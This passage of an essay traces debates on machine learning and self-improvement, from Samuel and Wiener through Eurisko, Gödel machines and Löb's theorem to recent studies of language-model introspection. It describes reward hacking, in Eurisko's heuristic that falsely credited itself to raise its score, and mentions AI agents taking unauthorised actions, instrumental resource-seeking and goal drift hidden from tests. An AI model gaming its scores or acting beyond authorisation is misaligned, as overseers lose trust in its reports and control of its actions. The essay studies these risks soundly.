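Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, after the mathematician Pesi Masani asked him to comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers. Samuel praised that paper as level-headed, but complained that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and gave the 1960 article as an example. He called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

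This was a reasonable report on the two decades after 1960, but a poor test of Wiener's warning, which concerned machines that learn and then act faster than people can follow. Few of the computers in use by 1981 learned at all. Samuel may have seen this problem himself. The file that holds his letter to Masani also contains leftover passages from his drafts. In one, which he left out of the final comments, he feared that recent advances in computer chips would have greatly increased Wiener's worry.

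### New knowledge, makers' wishes and a machine's own aims

The saying that computers do only what people tell them to do combines three claims: that a machine cannot produce new knowledge, that it cannot act against its makers' wishes, and that it cannot have aims of its own. Samuel defended all three together, but any one could be false even if the other two were true.

The claim about new knowledge is the easiest to test, and it has failed. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would discover an important new mathematical theorem. He and his colleagues already had a program that could prove theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and at least one of its proofs was shorter than the book's. But those theorems were already known, and a proper test needs a question that nobody has answered.

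Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, picked 68 he considered important and difficult. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their answers in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step.

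OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra proved one conjecture in 16 hours of working time for $247 and found a counterexample to another in 15 hours for $218. In further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000 across all attempts. One of these was the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 is an example. Erdős had conjectured that the largest number in such a set can't be smaller than the largest in a doubling sequence of the same length by more than some fixed factor. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts.

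The model could not have copied these answers, since nobody had published any. This precaution matters because published answers have been mistaken for new ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature.

A sceptic could still ask how new the ideas are. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper that accompanies the test, warns that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell whether this has happened. This is a fair caution about originality, but existing methods can still produce new knowledge. If every theorem counts as "put in" along with the axioms it follows from, then human mathematicians have never discovered anything either, and it is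 no reassurance that a machine cannot go beyond what its programmers put into it.

Astra's success rate was low, but AI results in mathematics soon became much more common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had posed 4,000 problems to its agents and claimed to have solved at least 372. OpenAI did not say which problems the agents had failed to solve, which limits what outsiders can learn from the announcement.

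A machine can act against its makers' wishes while following their instructions, if what they specify differs from what they want. Wiener's best examples are about this difference. Suppose the military trains a machine on a war game whose rules for victory do not quite match what the country wants. The machine might find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival, while doing exactly what its programmers told it to do. Wiener compared this to magic in folk tales, which gives people what they ask for rather than what they meant. Samuel's insistence that a machine is not a genie missed the point, because Wiener was worried about machines taking instructions literally, which does not require a will.

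A harmless example comes from mathematics. In November 2026 a French student launched a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, and within days it reported more than 2,600 solutions. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that some were valid proofs of questions that were misstated in Lean. Lean's checker accepts these proofs because it tests only whether a proof fits the statement as written.

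Lean is nevertheless a partial answer to Wiener's point about speed, because a computer can check a proof far faster than a person can understand it, so people can trust a result before they know why it is true. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question, and most human purposes are much harder to state than a conjecture about whole numbers. Even in mathematics the checking is incomplete. Hindustan Times reports that only 127 of OpenAI's 372 claimed solutions came with code that guarantees their logic, and that mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the breakthroughs are. OpenAI says the same model spent 88 hours on a famous problem about the flow of fluids. Outside mathematics, AI agents in 2026 took actions that nobody had authorised, some against real computer systems.

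The claim that a machine cannot have aims of its own is the hardest to settle, partly because Wiener and Samuel disagreed about it less than Samuel supposed. In the earlier paper that Samuel praised, Wiener had written that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity, not from "an independent will". In 1960 he still wrote about the purpose that people put into the machine, and urged them to be sure it was the one they really wanted.

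Samuel also offers too narrow a choice between magic and an illusory human will. Newell and Simon told Fortune's readers that a person is no more or less determined than a computer, since genes and experience program people too, but they did not conclude that people have no aims. Even if a person's ambition comes entirely from their upbringing, it is still theirs in the sense that matters to anyone who opposes them, and its origin does not determine who can change it later.

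Samuel also accepted most of what the pessimists' argument requires when he allowed for "subsidiary intentions". A machine that works out its own steps towards a goal may adopt instrumental goals, such as acquiring more resources, that the programmer never considered and would have forbidden. Samuel assumed that these intentions would be acceptable if the programmer had specified the rules for deriving them. His own program should have made him doubt this, since he wrote its rules but could not foresee its play.

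### When nobody writes the method

Samuel's confidence that people would stay in control of machines came from his experience of programming. To write a program that does a job, a programmer has to know some method for doing it, even a clumsy one. If machines can gain abilities only in this way, their makers will always understand how to do a task before the machines can do it.

Engineers who train a network have to understand the training procedure, but not the method that the network ends up using. OpenAI's engineers could not have shown Astra how to settle Erdős's conjecture about sums, because no one knew how. Similarly, people bred faster horses for centuries by keeping the fast ones, with little idea of how a horse's muscles work.

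The checkers program was halfway between the two. Samuel chose each feature himself and knew what it meant, so he could look at the weights after a day's play and see how much weight the program gave each feature. Nobody can interpret the weights of a modern network this way. Modern networks descend from the Perceptron, the kind of machine that Samuel treated as a remote exception. He thought people would need to know how the brain's connections are arranged before they could build anything similar. But training finds a useful arrangement by itself, and that arrangement need not match the brain's.

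Samuel's defenders can reply that training takes much human skill. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing about an earlier generation of systems, insisted that machine learning "is not magic". Engineers analyse the problem, choose and connect the algorithms, and may spend months collecting the right data. This is true, and it supports part of Samuel's premise, since people must still understand how to train a model. But they can know how to make a model better at proving theorems without knowing how it proves them, or how it will behave in a situation that its training never covered.

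Samuel said that people's ability to control a mechanical brain would grow to the extent that their understanding of it grew. He meant this to be reassuring, because he assumed the understanding would come first. Wiener had stated nearly the same principle as a warning, writing that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. Engineers can now improve a network's performance without understanding the result any better, and by Samuel's principle their control would not improve either.

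## What stopped early programs from improving themselves without limit?

I. J. Good predicted dates for his intelligence explosion, and they have all passed. Muehlhauser (2016) collected them in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he settled on 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. He was never certain of these dates, and in 1962 he also wrote that if he was wrong, people would still get machines that retrieve information, translate languages and write poetry at great speed, but without much inspiration.

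A more famous date is probably not genuine. In his 1970 Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and soon after have incalculable powers. Darrach added that many of Minsky's colleagues found this a little wishful and asked for 15 years.

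Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, according to the histories Muehlhauser consulted. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". There is good reason to believe him, because Darrach was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about. He also described the robot hurrying from room to room, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the laboratory was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him.

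The prediction Minsky published under his own name was vaguer but still too hopeful. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Many of his colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

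These failures show that the forecasters underestimated the difficulty, but they don't show what it was. The programs people actually wrote are better evidence of that, because some did change themselves, and their programmers recorded where they got stuck.

### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, spent the summer of 1957 at an IBM research centre, trying to make a computer work out its own methods. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a small imaginary computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner", as The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported the following January. Herman ran a program, and the learner kept changing it. Each place in the program could hold any of several instructions. The learner tried many programs and, for each place, favoured the instruction that had most often been there when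 a run succeeded.

Herman learned to solve the problems, but very slowly. It made several hundred thousand errors before its first success at one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was not satisfied with how it had succeeded. He said he was about as close to his goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

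The learner could check whether a run had succeeded, but it had no model of the program it was changing. After a successful run, it could not distinguish the instructions that had produced the right answer from those that had merely been present. It could identify the useful ones only by their appearing in successful runs more often than the others, which takes a great many runs.

Harder tasks make this much worse. Suppose two tasks each take 300,000 attempts to learn. If the machine gets credit only when it does both correctly in the same run, it will need about 300,000 × 300,000 attempts, or 90 billion. If it can learn them separately, it needs only 600,000. Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, found that splitting problems into parts and tackling the parts in order of difficulty helped. They also compared machines that scored single instructions with machines that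 didn't, and concluded that scoring could help.

But someone has to know where to split the problem, and that takes some of the understanding the machine was supposed to acquire for itself. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that people can program a machine to search for a solution even when they don't know how to find one themselves. Friedberg's results show how much computation such a search takes when nothing guides it.

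### How Eurisko edited its own rules

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which he developed at Stanford University from 1976, was guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. Lenat's earlier program AM had used a fixed set of heuristics to explore mathematics, and its progress dwindled because it could not invent new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat assumed this would be easy to fix by making heuristics one more subject for the program to explore.

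AM invented concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp, such as replacing one function with another. In mathematics, these changes often produced another useful concept. In *EURISKO* (1983), Douglas Lenat attributed this to a deep relationship between Lisp and mathematics, which he had not appreciated at first. Lisp has no such relationship to heuristics, or rules of thumb, and when he applied the same changes to good heuristics, the results were nearly always useless and often worse than useless.

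Lenat's solution was to divide each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots instead of writing it as one block of code. He called the record containing these slots a unit. The table shows a simplified unit for a heuristic that Eurisko found while designing warships for a game. The slot names are Lenat's, but the wording and the number are illustrative.

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | The task is about a type of weapon |
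| IfTrulyRelevant | The weapon cannot hit anything at one of the ranges |
| ThenConjecture | A ship should not carry many of them |
| Worth | 500 (on a scale from 0 to 1000) |
| MyCreator | The person or heuristic that made this unit |

If a program changes "at one of the ranges" to "at any range", or "weapon" to "defensive screen", it gets another rule that makes sense and is worth testing. A random change to a page of Lisp usually produces nonsense. The slots in Eurisko's rules showed what each part of a rule was for, which gave the program a crude self-model.

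Everything in Eurisko was a unit, including the heuristics. A heuristic that looked for ways to modify concepts could also modify other heuristics, or itself, so Lenat did not need a separate class of rules about rules. Eurisko later created one, mainly for what Lenat called aesthetic reasons, and kept it because it detected that these rules took much longer to run on other heuristics than on ordinary concepts. Eurisko's main loop was also stored as units. It chose a topic, then a task within the topic, then a heuristic to apply to the task, and afterwards reviewed what had happened.

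This arrangement let Eurisko repair some of its own faults. The quick test in the first slot was supposed to take much less time than the thorough test in the second. Heuristics that Eurisko had written itself often broke this rule, and the program could detect the fault from its own records and correct it.

### What Eurisko achieved, and how some of its rules cheated

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet and then fight one another. The rules fill more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered the 1981 national tournament although nobody on the project had played the game or seen it played. Eurisko's fleet won all six rounds. The organisers then changed the rules in ways that cancelled most of the fleet's unusual features, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

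Eurisko designed these fleets by simulating battles and adjusting the Worth of each component according to the results. The Worth of energy guns, for example, started at 500 and fell to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to make the guns harmless. From this Eurisko derived the heuristic in the table, which instead attributes the guns' weakness to their inability to hit at long range. Lenat still thought it a good rule, but Eurisko had reached it by mistake, since a program can't learn why it won from a measure that records only wins and losses.

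People had to enter 146 units about the game by hand before Eurisko could start. According to a wiki article by Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox, Lenat left the program running each night and checked it in the morning, sometimes removing errors and unpromising heuristics or adding new ones. The journalist George Johnson reports that every MyCreator slot contained Lenat's name at the start, and that over time more and more contained the name of a heuristic. This is good evidence that Eurisko was producing its own material, but it does not show how much of that material would have survived without Lenat's morning inspections.

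The MyCreator slot also let heuristics get credit for work they had not done. Eurisko ran a heuristic more often if that heuristic had created useful things. One heuristic wrote its own name into the MyCreator slots of valuable heuristics it had not made, so its standing rose and Eurisko ran it more often, though it did no useful work. This happened without any intent to deceive. Eurisko generated many variants and kept those that scored well, and this one scored well because it changed the record on which the score depended.

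Friedberg's learner sometimes accidentally credited instructions that had done nothing. Eurisko had a more serious problem, because its heuristics could edit anything, including the credit records used to judge them. A designer can put those records out of the program's reach, but the program then loses some of its access to itself. Lenat also read the results and deleted the heuristics that cheated, which works only while a person can recognise them.

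### Why Eurisko ran out

Lenat had stored the main loop as units so that Eurisko could improve its own control program. He reported that such changes "always resulted in bugs", and blamed the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko could improve its rules about warships and some of its rules about rules, but not the process that applied them. In terms of Minsky's two requirements, its model of itself was good enough for improving single heuristics but too poor for improving the program as a whole.

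Improving heuristics also took a lot of work. To judge a new heuristic, a program may have to use it to create a dozen concepts and then test each one. Lenat estimated that this took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept. A better heuristic can still be worth that effort, but the program will find fewer useful heuristics than useful concepts in the same time.

The heuristics that applied to every subject, such as "generate possibilities and test them", rarely led to a useful result, so their Worth fell. The valuable ones applied to a single subject, and each subject has a limited amount to discover. When Eurisko began to run out of ideas about Traveller, its list of tasks for the game shrank over several days, until the program merged it back into the list for games in general.

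For each new subject, people had to type in new concepts and starting heuristics. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg identify this as the great limitation of both AM and Eurisko. Lenat evidently agreed, because in his next project, Cyc, he tried to give a computer a large stock of common-sense knowledge, most of which people wrote by hand.

### The bootstrap fallacy

After several decades of such attempts, many AI researchers and cognitive scientists concluded that it was a mistake to expect any machine to improve itself without limit. They called this the bootstrap fallacy. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the American computer scientist J. Storrs Hall set out their reasons and then argued against them. He agreed that all existing programs had stalled, and that AM and Eurisko had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted. He disputed only the conclusion that every possible program would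 stall too.

Some of the evidence for limits on self-improvement came from animals and people. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they could never build an artificial chimpanzee. People learn fastest in childhood and then level off, and nobody has seen a human mind improve itself explosively.

A more theoretical argument concerned inductive bias, a learner's preference for some general rules over others. Any set of examples fits countless rules, so a learner needs such preferences to learn anything. Strong preferences make learning fast in the situations they suit and poor elsewhere, while weak ones make it too slow to be practical on any problem of realistic size. On this view, every practical learner works well on only a limited range of problems. Eurisko fits this pattern well, since its general heuristics almost never worked and its specific ones did not transfer to other problems.

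Compilers are a simpler example of stalling. An optimising compiler turns a program into a faster version that gives the same results, and engineers can apply it to its own code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that the first application might make the compiler 20 per cent faster, the second 3 per cent, and later ones nothing, for a total gain of about 24 per cent. The process stops because the faster compiler has no new ways to speed up a program. Yampolskiy therefore distinguishes software that improves from software that gets better at improving, and in 2015 he knew of no working example of the second kind.

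Hall replied that evolution has already escaped this limit. Evolution searches for better designs, as AM searched for concepts, and each success makes the space of further possibilities larger. By the logic of the bootstrap fallacy, it should have stopped at single-celled life. It continued, which suggests that some method keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, although Hall could not say what the method is.

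Hall thought the scientific community was an even better example. Each scientist has a bias, a limited memory and a short life, and may spend a career defending a wrong theory. But the community includes many different biases, and over time it finds one that fits. Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn. If engineers could build one machine with human intelligence, they could build a community of them, so machines could in principle also learn without limit.

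This is a good answer to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but it doesn't show that improvement will be fast. Evolution took billions of years, and science has progressed with a growing number of scientists. There is now a good deal of evidence on the separate question of whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. Hall himself did not expect a sudden explosion. He thought that machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists, in large numbers, and that the first machines with human-level intelligence would work as "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He seems to have got the order wrong, since programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did.

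Hall's reply also weakens Eurisko as evidence for either side. A program should stall if unlimited improvement begins only above a threshold of ability it has not reached, but also if no such threshold exists. The failures before 2007 therefore cannot settle which view is right.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Friedberg's and Lenat's programs kept changes that appeared to work, but this test was often unreliable. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would avoid this problem by changing itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

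1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, which may be a poor one. This program runs and earns rewards, and the aim is to make the expected total of future rewards as high as possible.
2. It also holds a list of axioms, statements that it takes as true. They describe how its hardware works, what its software was at the start, what it can assume about its surroundings, and how to calculate the expected reward.
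3. A second program, the proof searcher, runs alongside the first. It works systematically through possible proofs and possible rewrites of the machine.
4. For each rewrite, the searcher looks for a proof of one particular statement: the expected reward from making the rewrite now is higher than the expected reward from leaving the software as it is and continuing to search.
5. If it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

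A made-up example shows what the machine has to prove. Suppose it has an hour left to run and earns one point for each problem solved. Its present method takes 10 seconds per problem, so it would earn 360 points. A rewrite would take 10 minutes to install and would halve the time per problem. That leaves 3,000 seconds at 5 seconds each, or 600 points, so the rewrite is better than keeping the old method. With only 15 minutes left, the machine would earn 60 points with the rewrite and 90 without it, so it should keep the old method. A full proof would also have to show that the new method gives correct answers, and that waiting would not give a better result.

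The machine compares making a rewrite now with continuing to search, which includes the option of making any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber could therefore show that, if the axioms are true, any rewrite the machine makes is the best decision available at that moment. He also avoided Wiener's problem of programs that revise programs that revise programs, with no policy best at every level. A Gödel machine needs only one level because its proof searcher can rewrite the solver, itself, or both.

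Nobody has made Gödel machines practical. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and a proof about a whole computer and its surroundings would be very long. Yampolskiy classes Gödel machines with brute-force methods, which he describes as guaranteed to find a better program if one exists but far too slow to use. However, a Gödel machine finds only improvements that can be proved from its axioms, so it would miss other changes that would help. An engineer can describe a computer chip exactly, but not customers, the weather or other machines, and if the axioms about these are false, a proof based on them doesn't show that a change will help.

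### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Faster computers would not remove a further difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They asked how a machine could build a more capable successor and be certain that the successor would pursue the same goal.

Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved, in some proof system T, that the action serves its goal. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. The first machine can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it has to rely on a general argument: the successor will act only when T proves that the action serves the goal, and whatever T proves is true, so all the successor's actions will serve the goal.

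The weak point is the claim that whatever T proves is true. Anyone who uses T believes this, but T cannot prove it about itself. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P.

For the proof, let □P mean "T proves P", and suppose that T proves □P → P, that is, "if T proves P, then P".

1. Just as a program can contain its own text, a sentence can refer to itself. So there is a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then P", and T proves that S is equivalent to □S → P.
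2. Suppose that T proves S. Then T also proves □S → P. Because T can verify its own proofs, it proves □S too, and from these two it proves P. T can follow this whole argument itself, so it proves □S → □P.
3. We assumed that T proves □P → P. Together with the previous step, this means that T proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
5. Since T can verify that proof, it proves □S. By step 3 it therefore proves P.

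Let P be "this action serves the goal", for some action that the first machine has not examined. To trust the successor in advance, the first machine must prove □P → P for every such action. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only when it can already prove P. If T proved □P → P for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1.

Some rewrites remain provable despite this obstacle. A machine can prove that a faster method of multiplication gives the same answers as the old one, because that proof is about multiplication and does not depend on trusting T in general. The obstacle arises when a machine hands over open-ended decisions to something that reasons as it does, as recursive self-improvement requires.

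The simplest way around this problem is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. If T0 is the weakest system, T1 is T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 is T1 plus the same axiom about T1, and so on. A machine that uses T100 can then prove that a successor using T99 is trustworthy. But the chain ends after 100 generations, and the proof systems get weaker while the machines are supposed to become more capable.

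Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to stop this decline. In one, the proof system contains an unspecified number, and the system trusts an otherwise identical system in which that number is one lower. Since nobody fixes the number, parent and successor can use what looks like the same system. They regarded this as only a partial answer, and their extension to uncertain surroundings, where a machine must use probabilities, was very crude.

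Later work has tried to do without certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. In the long run it comes to treat its future estimates as more reliable than its current ones. It needs far too much computation for practical use, and its guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't show how reliable any particular estimate is.

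### What follows for machines that improve by testing

Most engineers build a new version, test it, and keep it if it does better, without relying on proofs of this kind. Yampolskiy cites Nivel and Thórisson, who argued that a machine that programs itself would have to do the same, because experiment is the only practical method. The language-model agents that now edit their own code also work this way.

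Löb's theorem does not stop such a machine, because the machine never tries to prove that its successor is trustworthy. Mathematicians face the same limit, since they cannot prove from within their own methods that those methods never lead to a falsehood, yet mathematics has advanced. An optimist who cites Löb or Gödel to show that machines cannot improve themselves makes the same mistake as someone who cites the halting problem to show that programmers cannot fix bugs.

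A machine that relies on testing gives up certainty. If a new version passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases, provided that the tests resemble its real work. Over many generations, small risks add up. If each accepted change has a 1 per cent chance of doing hidden damage, the chance that 100 changes do none is only 37 per cent.

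Selection increases the risk, as Eurisko's cheating heuristic showed. When a program generates thousands of versions and keeps the highest scorers, it favours both versions that are better and versions that exploit a flaw in the scoring. More tests of the same kind would not reveal that flaw, so someone has to check how a version earned its score or keep some tests out of the selection.

The early failures give less reason for optimism than they seem to. Herman stalled because it changed its program blindly. Eurisko stalled for reasons that Lenat could list, including its poor grasp of programming and its need for people to supply knowledge of each new subject. These were serious shortages, but a program that began with a wide knowledge of code and of the world would not have them. It would still have to spend resources testing changes to its own methods, and work out which ones had helped.

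Pessimists can take Löb's theorem as bad news about safety. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted proofs so that a machine's goals would survive thousands of rewrites. Without such proofs, a machine that improves by testing may still become more capable, since capability is fairly easy to test. But a change in its goals could easily go unnoticed if it didn't affect its test scores.

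## Can today's AI systems read and understand themselves?

Eurisko could edit its own rules sensibly because Lenat had divided them into labelled slots. A modern AI agent has something similar in its scaffold and prompts, but not in its weights. Any good language model can predict the effect of changing three to ten in the scaffold instruction "If a test fails, try again up to three times", because it has learned from a lot of similar text.

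An agent could also open the file that holds its weights, if its developers allowed it to. It would find the names and sizes of the network's layers, which process the input in stages, and could work out the network's general design from them. It could average the weights or list the ones that had changed since the last version, but this would not show it how the network does long division, for example. People can't yet work out what methods most weights encode either, so no textbook could have taught the agent how to do it.

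*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) concludes that an agent that rewrites only its scaffold modifies only part of itself. The paper found no established evidence that deployed models can access and control their own weights.

A model might still know things about itself without reading its weights, as people know they are hungry without studying their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example of privileged access, the philosophers' term for a way of knowing one's own state that other people lack. Conversation alone can't show whether a model has privileged access, because models have learned from many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them. In one experiment, a model correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But it answered after writing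 a sentence, and later tests showed that it relied on cues in the sentence that any reader could use. Zhang and colleagues reported that models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with an outsider's. For example, they asked what the second letter of the model's answer would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to predict immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

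Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. The table gives the accuracy of two of these models on new kinds of task.

| | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

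GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, although GPT-4o was more capable. More data would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions about itself partly followed the change, matching its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

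Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would have written, then picking out the letter. This would explain why models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent.

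*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, which would give each an advantage on its own outputs without introspection. The study compared models' statements about grammar with the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, claims privileged access for leading models on a new set of tests, though success on one task did not readily carry over to others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the results mixed.

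Even if a model can simulate itself, this would do little to help it redesign itself. The simulation only runs the model's existing weights, so it would not show what would happen if some of those weights were different. Anyone with a copy of the model can also get the same information by running it and reading its output.

### Describing habits it was trained into

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways, without training them to describe the behaviour, and then asked them about it. A model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

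One model learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, and its answers about itself showed awareness of this every time. A model trained to write insecure code showed awareness of this 85 per cent of the time. Other models learned a game in which they had to get someone to say a secret word without saying it themselves. Their answers revealed knowledge of the word 66 per cent of the time when it was "ring" and 56 per cent when it was "spring".

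Bozoukov and colleagues produced all this by making a very small addition to a single layer, without changing the original weights. They could also replace that addition with one fixed list of numbers, added to the network's activations. These are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text, and unlike the weights, they change with every input. The lists for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common, and when the researchers swapped them, the network described itself accurately only 10 to 22 per cent of the time.

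The simplest explanation is that training a model to make risky choices also makes it more likely to answer "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The answer is true, and it is useful to someone checking the model for hidden training. But the model could give it without examining itself, because the answer may be just another effect of the same training.

### Noticing a planted concept

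A stricter test is to change something inside the network and see whether the model reports the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

1. He recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The remainder is a list of numbers that represents the concept of dust.
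2. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one.
3. On some trials, he added the list to the activations at one layer while the model dealt with the question.
4. He counted a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise the model might have inferred the injection from its own odd output.

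Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so they had not simply made it agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey did not explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

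Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models, and they disagree about what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models. At the best layers, the Qwen model reported an injection 54 per cent of the time but named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could identify what was injected, its wrong guesses should at least have been related to it. Some of the apparent detection was a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions. At one of the better settings, injections made Qwen claim 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

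In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found more sensitivity to content in a smaller Qwen model. Its detection of injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent after they showed it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's choices among nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected concept becomes more likely to appear in the output whether or not the model has recognised it.

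Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting a change to their activations. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. They could not run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey had used, and they accept that training could probably teach a model the difference.

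Even a model that locates a disturbance correctly may not be doing anything very impressive. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed the activations for one sentence out of nine and asked a model which it was. The fully trained model was right 89.6 per cent of the time at the best setting. They also trained a simple classifier to find the sentence from the network's activations at the end of the prompt. On a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. A simple classifier can therefore detect traces of a disturbance even in an untrained network.

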